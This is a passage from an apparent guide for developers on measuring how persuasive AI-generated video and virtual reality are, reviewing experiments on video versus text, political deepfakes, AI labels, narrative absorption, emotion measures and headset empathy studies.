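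None of the conversations detectably changed support for climate policies or willingness to donate to a climate cause. Policy support is the outcome closest to a rating of the apartment proposal, so the study gives little reason to expect a talking nurse to win over opponents of the plan. But it could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers conservatively calculated that comparing two groups of about 95 people could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.41 standard deviations, which is four or five times the advantage that Wittenberg and colleagues found for video.

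The unnamed woman and the text chatbot are the closest match, since both played an ordinary person with the same facts and no special persuasive strategy. People who met the woman made 0.40 more sustainable choices than the chatbot group. They saw a face, heard a synthetic voice and spoke their replies, while the chatbot group read and typed. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could have produced the result. Five minutes of talking may also cover more material than five minutes of typing.

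Separating the effect of voice from that of image requires at least a voice-only group, which *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) included. Its 92 participants spent about seven minutes with either a neutral chatbot or an AI version of their older self, presented as text, voice or a photorealistic avatar. All three versions strengthened people's sense of connection to their future selves, with no significant differences between formats. The avatar increased the vividness of the future self most, by 1.08, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text.

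With about 23 people per group, however, the researchers could expect to detect only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more. The result therefore rules out a very large advantage for avatars but not a smaller, useful one. Feeling close to an older version of oneself is also different from changing one's mind about a policy.

Researchers can separate the components of a recorded film more cleanly than those of a live conversation. They could give separate groups the transcript, the soundtrack alone, the silent film with captions, and the full film. Suppose the soundtrack moves people 1 point more than the transcript, the captioned silent film also 1 point more, and the full film 4 points more. Voice and image would then reinforce each other, because their separate effects add up to only 2 points. If the full film moved people only 2 points more than the transcript, the two effects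 would add together without reinforcing each other.

### Fabricated clips of politicians

Research on deepfakes, clips that falsely show a real person saying or doing something, mostly concerns damage to reputations. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, reports experiments with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In the design Petrova describes, participants watched either a genuine political address or a manipulated one. In the manipulated videos, the American politician Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, or the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma appeared to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

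Participants found the manipulated clips much less believable than the genuine ones, but their opinion of the politician still fell, most of all among the politician's own supporters. Participants' views on the issues did not shift with it, and Americans who saw the Pelosi clip did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Most of the damage to the politician's reputation had faded within a week.

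The deepfake results are nearly the reverse of what Wittenberg and colleagues found about believability and persuasion. Their authentic videos increased belief modestly compared with transcripts, and agreement even less, while the deepfakes lowered opinions of a politician despite widespread doubt. A developer therefore can't infer persuasion from believability, or vice versa. A test using a film about an invented council member should also measure opinions of the member and the zoning plan separately, since opinions of the member could fall while opinions of the plan stay the same.

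The experiment doesn't show that video caused the damage, because the politician said different things in the manipulated speech and the genuine one. A written report of the same false statement might have done just as much harm.

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* (Hedrih, 2025) reports an Irish experiment that presented the same false story to participants in different forms, including deepfakes and plain text. An undergraduate student made the deepfakes, which reduced willingness to vote for the targeted politicians, but not consistently more than the text did.

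What video adds to text may vary by topic. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared false text, AI-generated still images and real video taken out of context, in a study of 982 Americans that covered two topics. The video was more credible and engaging for Russia's invasion of Ukraine but not for the disappearance of flight MH370. Because the video was real footage, the result applies to AI-generated video only by inference.

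### Visible faults

A generated film might do worse than a human-made one because it looks or sounds wrong. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Seeing Believing?*, which reports three preregistered online experiments with 333, 355 and 365 Americans. They used a film in which an actor explained viruses, and in two experiments they added ordinary distortions, such as a ghostly double image, an echo, or a one-second delay between picture and sound.

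The remaining experiment used AI. Participants saw the original film or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both. A persuasion test could use the same design to separate the effect of the voice from that of the image.

Visual distortions and deepfake faults made the message less credible and the speaker less vivid, but had little effect on how much people learned. The researchers deliberately chose a neutral subject and did not measure attitudes, so a developer can't use their results to estimate how many points of support the housing film would lose if a face flickered. The loss could be close to zero, because credibility and persuasion are only loosely related.

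The researchers made these fakes in 2023 by pasting a small animated portrait over the actor's face. Current generators make fewer obvious mistakes, so visible faults probably reduced the films' persuasive effect more then than they would now. This reduction may shrink with each new model version, even if nothing else about the films changes. To track it, researchers could have a separate group mark the visible faults in each film, then check whether films with more faults shift viewers' attitudes less.

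### Labels

The leading experiment on AI labels used text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Participants saw the message labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share, although more than nine in ten participants believed them.

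Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The data are from 2024, and trust in AI may have changed since.

Other experiments have found a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. The results may differ partly because researchers measure different things. Someone can call an argument unpersuasive because a machine wrote it and still shift their attitude a few points toward it.

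Labels may reduce the persuasive effect of video more than that of text. The case for paying college athletes is equally strong whoever writes it, but the housing film relies on a nurse's testimony. A label tells viewers that the nurse may not exist, which removes a piece of evidence. However, the politicians in the deepfake experiments lost support even among people who doubted the footage.

The wording probably matters too. The text labels presented the AI as an expert in American policy, while a typical video label says only that AI made the clip. A developer could compare three versions:

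- "Made with AI."
- "The people in this film are not real."
- "A campaign made this film to win your support."

Only the last one reveals an intention to persuade, and that kind of disclosure weakened a chatbot's influence in a British experiment. Researchers could also put the same disclosure on the human-made film to check whether viewers are reacting to the AI or to the campaign.

### Is video weak, or do experiments hide its strength?

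When viewers and readers pay equal attention, human-made political video is slightly more persuasive than a transcript. The evidence on AI-generated video is much more limited and so far shows no clear advantage over text of similar length. One reading is that video adds little, and that a developer who has already tested a text model has measured most of the risk.

The other reading is that these experiments remove video's main strength, its ability to attract attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure. Participants who have to finish a transcript give it attention it would rarely get on a phone. David Rand, who worked on the study with Wittenberg, suggests in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that people scrolling through a feed may be more likely to stop for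 a video than for text. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that exposure to digital content in general varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

Suppose 1,000 residents scroll past a post about the apartments. If the post is the film, 300 watch it and move by 5 points on average. If it is an article, 60 read it and move by 3 points. Averaged over all 1,000 residents, the film's effect is 1.5 points and the article's is 0.18. The film's effect is about eight times the article's across all residents, though less than twice as large among those who paid attention.

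The film's own effect has also fallen, from 5 points to 1.5. Forced exposure can understate video's advantage over text while overstating the influence of both. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a very large gap between the effects of forced and natural exposure to chatbot persuasion. In the field experiment of 3,160 people, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group assigned to a single, openly persuasive conversation.

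Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk, since chatbots can't force anyone into a political argument. The two kinds of persuasion also differed in style, so exposure may not explain the whole gap. Kalla's conclusion applies only partly to video, because a social network can play a video that the user didn't request.

The two readings are compatible. Video could be little more persuasive than text among people who watch it, but still help a campaign a lot by getting people to stop scrolling. The first claim has reasonable support, at least for human-made clips. The second is plausible, but Rand offered it as a possibility, and the experiments on video and text described here did not test it.

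A developer could test it with an imitation social media feed. Software would place the housing film in some participants' feeds, the article in others' and a gardening post in the rest, and everyone could scroll as they liked. The researchers would record how long each person stayed on the post, then compare the three groups' ratings, including those of people who scrolled straight past. Comparing only the people who stopped would bring back self-selection. Adding groups who have to watch the film or read the article would show how much of any advantage the film has comes from attracting attention and how much from its effect on people who watch it.

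## Measuring absorption in a story and emotional impact

People who watch the housing film to the end may not be equally absorbed in it. One viewer may forget the room around her while the nurse waits for her bus, and another may be thinking about dinner. Psychologists call this absorption "narrative transportation", and for about 25 years they have studied whether it explains why stories change minds. Nearly all of their research used human-made stories, many of them printed.

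### How absorption might change a mind

Green and Brock (2000) set out the standard account of absorption in a story in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. An absorbed reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the events of the story. Building on the psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of reading to travel, they describe a reader who loses touch with some facts about the real world and comes back slightly changed. They meant the theory to cover viewers and listeners too.

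They suggest three ways in which absorption could change beliefs:

- Less counterarguing. Someone caught up in a story is less willing, or less able, to stop and dispute what it implies.
- Resemblance to experience. People form strong attitudes from things that happen to them, and a vivid story may have a similar effect.
- Attachment to characters. A viewer who has come to like the nurse may give more weight to what the nurse believes.

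Older theories of persuasion focused on how much thought people give to a message. Someone who thinks hard about an argument compares it with her own knowledge and opinions, whereas an absorbed viewer's thoughts stay on the story. On Green and Brock's account, a viewer could come to support the apartments without thinking much about zoning.

A high absorption score isn't evidence of manipulation, even if absorption reduces counterarguing, because honest films absorb people too. But if the theory is right, absorption makes a false claim more dangerous, because fewer viewers will question it.

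### The questionnaire and its film version

Green and Brock's Transportation Scale has 15 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), so totals run from 15 to 105. Eleven statements apply to any story, and the other four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or things.

Markus Appel and colleagues published a six-item version in 2015. According to doc.surf, an online reference site, this version has two items on thinking, one on feeling, two on imagery and one general item. In their review *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) report that researchers regularly use the original scale for audiovisual stories with small wording changes.

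| Original statement | Wording for the housing film | In the short version? |
|---|---|---|
| "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." | I was mentally involved in the film while watching it. | Yes |
| "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended." | I wanted to learn how the film ended. | Yes |
| "The narrative affected me emotionally." | The film affected me emotionally. | Yes |
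| "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative." (reverse-scored) | I found my mind wandering while watching the film. | No |
| "While reading the narrative I had a vivid image of Katie." | While watching the film I had a vivid image of the nurse. | Yes, with the story's own characters |

The imagery items don't transfer well to film. A reader has to imagine Katie's face, but a film shows the nurse's, so almost anyone who looked at the screen could agree with them. A developer comparing the film with its transcript might find more "absorption" in the film group just because of these items. Reporting them separately would reveal the problem. Doc.surf describes a Video Transportation Scale by Williams and colleagues, who removed the references to written text and cut the scale to five questions.

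Another option is the narrative engagement scale by Rick Busselle and Helena Bilandzic. It separately measures understanding of the story, attention, emotion and the sense of being there (which overlaps with presence in virtual reality). A developer can use the separate scores to find which part of the experience differs between two films. The total score correlates at 0.73 to 0.86 with the Transportation Scale, so the same result on both scales should not be counted as two independent findings.

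### Green and Brock's experiments

In three of their four experiments, Green and Brock gave undergraduates "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story about a little girl, Katie, who is stabbed to death by a psychiatric patient at a shopping mall. To check that the scale could detect a duller story, they wrote a version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle. In a group of 38 students, readers of the murder story averaged 73.9 on the scale and readers of the bubbles story averaged 62.3.

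Green and Brock split the 97 participants in the first experiment at the median absorption score and compared the halves. The more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more common, scoring 11.4 against 10.3 on an index made from two questions with eight options each. They also rated Katie more warmly, at 48 out of 60 against 43. The differences in belief were small and not always statistically significant in a single experiment. But when Green and Brock combined the three experiments, the more absorbed readers' views were closer to the story on all four belief measures.

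Green and Brock needed a new way to measure counterarguing. Researchers who study ordinary arguments ask people to list their thoughts, then count how many are for and against. But readers of the murder story wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither. So in the second experiment, with 69 students, they asked readers to reread the text and circle any "false notes", meaning passages that contradicted a fact or made no sense. They called the task Pinocchio circling. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages each, and the less absorbed half circled between 10 and 11.

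That fits the idea that absorbed people argue back less. But noticing false notes could also have stopped some readers from becoming absorbed.

A film test could use the same task. After giving their ratings, participants would watch the film again and press a key whenever something seemed false, then say whether they objected to a claim, to a character's behaviour or to the picture. Without that last step, researchers would count a key press prompted by a flickering hand as resistance to the film's case for apartments.

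Green and Brock also varied the story's label, telling some readers it was a newspaper report and others that it was fiction. In the third experiment, they told a further group that it was a doctor's dream. The labels generally made no difference to absorption or beliefs. In the first experiment, however, about a third of readers got the label wrong or couldn't say what it was. Among readers who remembered the label, the few differences in belief went in both directions across the experiments. An AI label on the housing film might likewise leave viewers just as absorbed, but Green and Brock tested only a "fiction" label, which is a different message from "made with AI".

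### What each meta-analysis compares

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have covered stories and persuasion. People often quote their figures side by side, even though they measure different things.

Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, pooled 132 effect sizes from 76 articles to find out how closely absorption goes together with people's responses. The correlations, which they adjusted for unreliable measurement, were:

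- 0.57 with feelings that matched the story
- 0.44 with attitudes that matched it
- 0.31 with intentions
- 0.26 with beliefs
- −0.20 with critical thoughts

These figures describe the difference between more absorbed and less absorbed people, not the effect of a story. A story that changed nobody's mind could still produce a correlation of 0.44 if people who already agreed with it found it more absorbing.

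Questionnaire design may also inflate the correlations. Studies that used Green and Brock's scale had an average correlation of 0.34 across all outcomes, while studies with other scales averaged 0.56. In most of the studies with other scales, participants first rated their feelings on positively worded items. Van Laer and colleagues suspect that this put people in a good mood, which raised their absorption scores. When Van Laer and colleagues left out the results on feelings, the gap between the scales disappeared.

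A follow-up, *Storytelling in the digital era* (van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti, 2019), pooled 138 effect sizes from 64 articles to test when absorption and persuasion are most closely linked. The correlation was 0.45 for commercial stories and 0.29 for others, 0.40 for stories by amateurs and 0.29 for professional ones, and 0.37 for people who received the story alone and 0.27 for people in company. A housing film made by a resident and watched by her neighbours alone on their phones would have two of the features associated with a closer link. These figures don't show that amateur films persuade more, because they are correlations between persuasion and absorption, and the studies of amateur stories may differ from the rest in other ways.

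To estimate a story's effect, researchers have to compare people who received it with people who did not. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled studies that had a control condition, such as no message or an unrelated one. Across 7,132 people, the correlation between receiving a story and holding attitudes that matched it was 0.19. With groups of equal size, that converts to about 0.39 standard deviations, or 10 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies with 978 people.

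*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the housing film because it included only radio, television and film. Across 63 comparisons with no message or an unrelated one, stories shifted attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations, or about 7 points. The effect seems to be larger in laboratories. With all outcomes pooled, it averaged 0.32 in laboratories and 0.11 in field experiments, and the field estimate was compatible with zero. The material was human-made and included feature films, so a two-minute clip could easily have a smaller effect.

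*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) compared how well people are persuaded by stories and by messages that give reasons and evidence without a story, such as brochures. It used 14 studies that measured outcomes both immediately and later. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 at follow-up, about two months later on average.

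The advantage could have stayed stable even if the persuasion itself faded. If a film's effect fell from 8 points to 5 while a brochure's fell from 5 to 2, the film would stay 3 points ahead. Twelve of the 14 studies were also about health, and people may have weaker prior opinions about health than about local building.

| Meta-analysis | Who is compared with whom | Result for attitudes | Points, if the standard deviation is 25 |
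|---|---|---|---|
| Van Laer and colleagues (2014) | More absorbed people with less absorbed people | Correlation of 0.44 | Not a treatment effect |
| Braddock and Dillard | People who received a story with a control group | 0.39 standard deviations | 10 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | People who received a film, television or radio story with people who received nothing or something unrelated | 0.28 | 7 |
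| Oschatz and Marker | People who received a story with people who received a non-story message | 0.17 at once, 0.19 later | 4 to 5 |

Mistaking van Laer's 0.44 for a treatment effect and converting it in the usual way would give an expected attitude shift from stories of about 24 points, more than twice the highest estimate in the table.

The advantage of stories over other messages is the least certain of these results. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 such comparisons and no significant difference, but their confidence interval for attitudes ran from −0.54 to 1.43, which rules out very little. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a correlation of only 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. That is close to Oschatz and Marker's result, but the two differ on the medium. The health meta-analysis found a significant effect for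 audio and video stories but not for print. Oschatz and Marker's immediate estimate was higher for print (0.23) than for audiovisual stories (0.08), although the difference was not reliable.

### Why mediation is hard to prove

The theory is that a film increases absorption, which in turn changes attitudes. This makes absorption a mediator, a step on the causal path from the film to the attitude. Randomly assigning viewers to watch the film lets researchers test whether it increases absorption, but not whether absorption changes attitudes, because absorption itself isn't randomly assigned. Researchers usually only ask viewers about absorption after the film, in the same questionnaire that measures the attitude.

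Suppose the housing film changes nobody's mind. Half the viewers already supported the apartments, and they rate the proposal 80 out of 100 and their absorption 5 out of 7. The other half were already opposed, and they rate the proposal 30 and their absorption 3. Absorption and support are then strongly correlated, even though the film had no effect on support.

This worry is realistic, because people seem to be absorbed more easily by stories close to their own lives. Van Laer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between absorption and familiarity with a story's topic or genre. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity, and those who had a gay friend or relative or knew about fraternity life were more absorbed. A tenant who has struggled to pay her rent would probably find the nurse's story gripping, and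 she may well have already wanted more apartments built.

Green and Brock checked for this problem in a separate study of 50 students, who stated their beliefs five to nine weeks before reading the story. Their earlier beliefs didn't significantly predict how absorbed they became, and absorption predicted how much some of their beliefs had changed. That is reassuring, but with 50 people the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3.

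A film test that collects baseline ratings can repeat the check with a much larger sample. Even with baseline ratings, a viewer who was in a good mood, paid close attention, or tends to trust films might be both more absorbed and more easily persuaded, without the absorption causing the persuasion.

The pooled evidence for mediation is also thin. Oschatz and Marker estimated that receiving a story instead of another message raised absorption by 0.21, and that the link between absorption and persuasion was 0.05. Multiplying the two gives 0.01, out of a total advantage for stories of 0.14. They detected no contribution from absorption at follow-up. Only seven of their studies had measured involvement in the story, and they warn that their statistical power was low. Van Laer and colleagues couldn't test mediation because too few studies reported the necessary correlations.

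### Changing absorption on purpose

A more convincing test assigns people at random to conditions that make them more or less absorbed in the same story. Green and Brock tried to do this with instructions. In their second experiment, they told some readers to immerse themselves like an actor preparing for a role, some simply to pay attention, and some to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. Average absorption was 73.9, 70.7 and 65.0 respectively, but the differences were not statistically reliable. Several people looking for hard words said they got caught up in the story and gave up on the task. In the third experiment, with 274 students, the acting instructions made no difference to absorption.

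In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock used a gentler story, about a boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe, and made the word-hunting instructions more forceful. This time absorption fell, from 63.8 to 59.0, and readers' beliefs and opinions of the characters were also less in line with the story. This is the paper's best evidence that absorption causes persuasion. But looking for hard words may also have put readers in a critical frame of mind, which could have reduced persuasion by itself.

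For the housing film, the equivalent would be to ask some viewers to count the camera cuts. The researchers would need four groups, as in this invented example:

| | Ordinary viewing | Counting cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in support after the housing film | 8 | 5 |
| Rise in support after the gardening film | 3 | 2 |
| Treatment effect of the housing film | 5 | 3 |

Counting cuts reduced the film's effect by 2 points. The gardening groups are needed because the task might change people's answers whatever they watch. If researchers had compared only the two housing groups, they would have put the reduction at 3 points.

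The result still wouldn't prove that absorption accounts for the 2 points, since viewers who count cuts may also miss part of the argument. A short memory test can check for this. In Green and Brock's second experiment, the people looking for hard words remembered the story roughly as well as everyone else. Disrupting absorption in several unrelated ways would also help, for example by pausing the film at random or showing its scenes out of order. If the film's effect fell by a similar amount each time, absorption would be the most likely explanation. Asking viewers to look for signs of AI would be a poor way to disrupt absorption, because it would also make them doubt that the nurse exists.

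### Measuring emotion

The cheapest way to measure emotion is to ask participants after the film how strongly they feel pity, anger, fear or hope. A developer can put these questions to thousands of people online. The questions should name the target of the emotion, because a viewer who is angry at the homeowners in the film will probably move towards the proposal, while one who is angry at the filmmaker will probably move away from it. Questionnaires can capture only feelings that people notice, remember and are willing to report.

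A rating at the end also can't show which scene produced the feeling. To find out, researchers ask viewers to rate the feeling with a slider as they watch. With one reading a second, a two-minute film yields 120 readings per person, and a peak at 70 seconds points to the scene on screen then or just before.

Green and Appel describe research in which people continuously rated their attention and sense of presence during a story, and both varied as the story went on. People in that research who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world, which doesn't fit well with the original idea that absorbed people leave the real world behind. Other researchers measured reaction times during film excerpts and found that attention was most focused at suspenseful moments.

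Operating the slider may interrupt the absorption that researchers want to study. A separate group of viewers should therefore give the continuous ratings, while the main sample just watches.

Sensors and cameras can record a reaction without interrupting the viewer:

| Measure | What the equipment records | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Slight changes in sweating, usually on the fingers or palm | Arousal, within a few seconds of an event | Whether the viewer is frightened, angry or delighted |
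| Heart rate | The time between heartbeats | A change in attention or arousal | Which of the two changed, since attention tends to slow the heart and arousal to speed it up |
| Facial coding | Movements of the face, on camera | A visible smile or frown at a given moment | What the viewer feels, since people smile out of politeness and often watch sad scenes with a still face |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Changes in brain activity within a fraction of a second | A particular emotion, or an opinion about zoning |

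Green and Appel warn against reverse inference, such as concluding that a viewer felt empathy because the researcher saw activity that often accompanies it. The same activity accompanies many other mental processes. One EEG study they cite linked absorption to working memory, attention, emotion and imagination, so no single signal is enough to measure it. They recommend combining such data with viewers' own reports.

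The same caution applies to simpler sensors. A car horn on the soundtrack would raise skin conductance just as the nurse's distress might. A control film for a sensor study therefore needs a similar number of cuts and similar changes in volume. A gardening film probably won't have these unless someone edits it to match.

Sensor studies also tend to be small, because each participant has to come to a laboratory. A 2026 study in *Psychology & Marketing* examined an AI-generated video advertisement with 20 students. A comparison between two groups of ten can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, nearly five times the average effect on attitudes that Rahmani and colleagues found. Taking thousands of readings from each person wouldn't help much, because there would still be only 20 people. A study of this size is useful for trying out equipment or choosing scenes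 to examine further, but it can't establish how an audience responds.

### More empathy, no more support

Even a real increase in emotion may not change attitudes. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested this with text. They had 1,654 American parents read about two possible climates in 2050, one after strong climate policies and one without them. Some parents read a factual report. Others read an AI-written letter, either from an unnamed person living in 2050 or one that appeared to come from their own child and was generated using the child's name, age, gender and location.

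Compared with the report, the letters raised empathy for people living in 2050 by 0.63 points (unnamed person) and 0.54 points (own child). Support for a package of climate policies changed by −0.01 and −0.05 on a 1–7 scale. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than about 0.18, or 3 points on a 0–100 scale. Participants could also give a $0.50 bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did so was 3 and 4 percentage points higher with the letters, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

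In the study by Powdthavee and colleagues, the letters raised parents' empathy by 0.63 points but had no detectable effect on their support for the policies. If the study had measured only empathy, the letters would have looked like a success. Parents with one more point of empathy supported the policies by 0.52 points more. If the same relationship had held for the empathy the letters added, support would have risen by about 0.33 points (0.63 × 0.52).

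One explanation is that the letters also had an effect that reduced support. Parents who read them thought the good future was less likely, by 0.42 and 0.30 points, and people who see a goal as out of reach may lose interest in policies to achieve it. Powdthavee and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. A simpler explanation is that empathy never caused the support. Parents who already cared about the climate may have felt more empathy for people in 2050 and also liked the policies.

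Powdthavee and colleagues planned in advance to analyse only people who opened both scenarios, which excluded 768 of the experiment's 2,422 participants. The report group kept 659 people, while the letter groups kept 515 and 480. If the groups began at about the same size, many more people were excluded from the letter groups, and the parents who remained in them may have differed from those who read the report. Planning an exclusion in advance doesn't make the remaining groups comparable, so the main analysis of a film test should include people who stopped watching.

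Because every group read similar content, the experiment also couldn't show whether the letters and the report both increased support relative to reading nothing.

### Which measures count as outcomes

A developer who wants to know whether a film changes minds should use as main outcomes the attitude rating, belief in any false or invented claims, and a real choice such as signing a petition. The choice is particularly important for emotional films. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis, links stories and intentions to emotional responses, and links statistics, beliefs and attitudes to cognitive ones. Signatures could therefore rise without a matching change in ratings, as in the petition experiments with chatbots.

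Developers should measure emotion as an outcome when the feeling itself could be the harm. If a film about a disaster leaves viewers frightened, developers should compare their fear with that of a control group, and ask again the next day to see whether it has passed. They should ask both groups how they feel in general, because a control group that watched a gardening film can't say how frightening the disaster was.

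Absorption, false notes, slider ratings and sensor readings can help explain a film's effect on attitudes, but no score on them, high or low, shows whether the film is persuasive or harmless. They are most useful for deciding what to test next. If the housing film shifted viewers' attitudes by only 2 points and most viewers said their minds wandered, a better-edited version might have a considerably larger effect, so the developer shouldn't treat 2 points as the most the model can achieve.

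Participants should rate the proposal and decide about the petition before they answer questions about absorption or feelings. Someone who has just reported that the nurse's story moved her deeply may feel that she ought to support the apartments, and her rating would then partly reflect having answered those questions first.

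## Testing in a headset: attitude change after virtual reality

A developer could also generate the nurse's kitchen as a 360-degree film or a fixed 3D scene, so that viewers wearing a headset stand in it while she opens her rent bill. The scene might be more persuasive when it surrounds viewers than when they watch it on a flat screen. Researchers have tested this idea since the late 2000s, almost always with worlds that designers built by hand or filmed with 360-degree cameras. Most of these designers had prosocial aims, such as increasing sympathy for refugees or homeless people. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about AI-generated worlds and worlds made to mislead.

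### How much the headset adds

The most useful estimate for a tester comes from Nikolaou's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *How good is “VR for Good”?* Its first study, written with Annika Schwabe and Hajo Boomgaarden, reviews 50 findings from 39 studies with 4,210 participants. It also pools 24 samples (1,878 people) in which one group saw material in a headset and another received the same content in a less immersive form, such as text or flat video. Attitudes were 0.21 standard deviations more positive after the headset version (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.34). If ratings of the apartment proposal had a standard deviation of 25, the headset would add about 5 points to the effect of the flat version, with a confidence interval of 2 to 8.5 points.

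That is roughly twice the advantage that Wittenberg and colleagues found for video over a transcript, but some of the effect may not come from immersion. Few of the studies checked whether participants had used virtual reality before, so many compared a familiar medium with an exciting new device. People who read a text often finished sooner than people in the headset. Most participants were students.

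Other meta-analyses cover related questions. *Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared stories in more and less immersive settings, and *Does VR take it all?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared virtual reality with flat screens for health messages. *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025) covered empathy, attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards disadvantaged groups. *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* (Martingano, Hererra and Konrath, 2021) and a meta-analysis by Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues (2020) focused on empathy.

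| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 24 samples, same content in a headset and in a less immersive medium | Attitudes: 0.21 |
| Ma and colleagues | 25 comparisons of stories in high and low immersion | Small gains in empathy and persuasion, a large gain in presence |
| Lee and colleagues | 28 health experiments | A moderate gain in persuasion |
| Canet and Marin-Garcia | 85 studies with several kinds of comparison | All outcomes: 0.44 in 66 older studies, 0.36 in 19 newer ones |
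| Martingano and colleagues | 43 studies, 5,644 people | Emotional empathy rose, cognitive empathy did not |
| Ventura and colleagues | 9 samples | Perspective-taking: 0.51. Empathy: 0.21, not distinguishable from zero |

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

The 0.44 is about twice the 0.21 partly because the comparisons differ. Canet and Marin-Garcia included studies that measured the same people before and after a headset session, and studies that compared one headset experience with another. When they analysed the studies that compared media separately, the headset's advantage was 0.53 over ordinary fixed-frame video and 0.28 over 360-degree video that viewers could turn on a flat screen. The 0.28 fell just short of statistical significance. Much of a headset's apparent benefit may therefore come from being able to look around, which a phone also allows.

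Canet and Marin-Garcia also report different effect sizes for different outcomes: 0.48 for empathy, 0.47 for intentions, 0.38 for attitudes and 0.14 for behaviour. The differences were not statistically significant, and only nine studies measured behaviour, but a tester who measured only empathy would probably get the largest effect.

The subject also matters. Experiences about refugees had an average effect of 0.56, compared with 0.09 for those about people whom viewers may blame for their own situation, such as people with addictions. A nurse who can't pay her rent is easy to sympathise with, so a film in favour of the apartments might do much worse if it followed their developer instead. Students aged 18 to 25 showed an effect of 0.42, while the estimate for the general public was 0.29 and not statistically significant.

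The dispute about empathy comes partly from small samples. Emotional empathy means feeling for someone, and cognitive empathy means working out how things look from their position. Martingano and colleagues found a gain only in emotional empathy, while Ventura and colleagues found a reliable gain only in perspective-taking, which is a form of cognitive empathy. But the interval around Ventura's estimate for empathy runs from −0.37 to 0.79, so it hardly contradicts Martingano's result. Another version of Ventura's paper gives 0.44 for empathy, with an interval that excludes zero. Martingano's team also defined virtual reality more broadly, counting projection rooms and sound-only simulations, and included studies of autistic children, in whom the effect was three times as large.

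Martingano and colleagues found that virtual reality raised empathy no more than cheaper exercises such as reading about people and imagining their experiences. This result is directly relevant to the choice of comparison.

### Becoming homeless

*Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) tested a headset experience similar to the nurse's story. In it, participants lost their job, chose which belongings to sell to pay the rent, and eventually sheltered on a bus. The first study, which had 117 participants according to Pacific Standard's *Virtual Reality Can Increase Empathy for the Homeless*, compared this with reading a story and imagining oneself in it. Over eight weeks the two groups reported similar levels of empathy, but the headset group's attitudes towards homeless people stayed more favourable, and more of them signed a petition for affordable housing.

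The second study added a group that went through the same events on a desktop computer and a group that only read facts. About 85% of the headset group signed the petition, compared with about 65% of the people who used the desktop version or read the story. Questionnaire answers didn't differ between these three groups, so a test without a behavioural task would have missed the effect, as with the chatbots that collected signatures.

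The desktop group makes this result persuasive because its members saw the same events. Enthusiasm for the equipment, or politeness towards the researchers who had provided it, could still explain some of the gap. Novelty could also have narrowed the gap. UPI reported that the researchers thought it might have distracted some participants.

The headset's advantage is harder to find when people are asked for money rather than a signature. In *Virtual Reality Increases Empathy but Not Donations Towards Child Refugees*, a preregistered trial, Martingano, Henritze and colleagues (2020) found that virtual reality raised empathy but not donations. They first reported, in a summary, that the gain in empathy persisted. A year later, in *The Limited Benefits of Using Virtual Reality 360-Videos to Promote Empathy*, Martingano (2021) called the gain temporary and reported that an audiobook did just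 as well for cognitive empathy.

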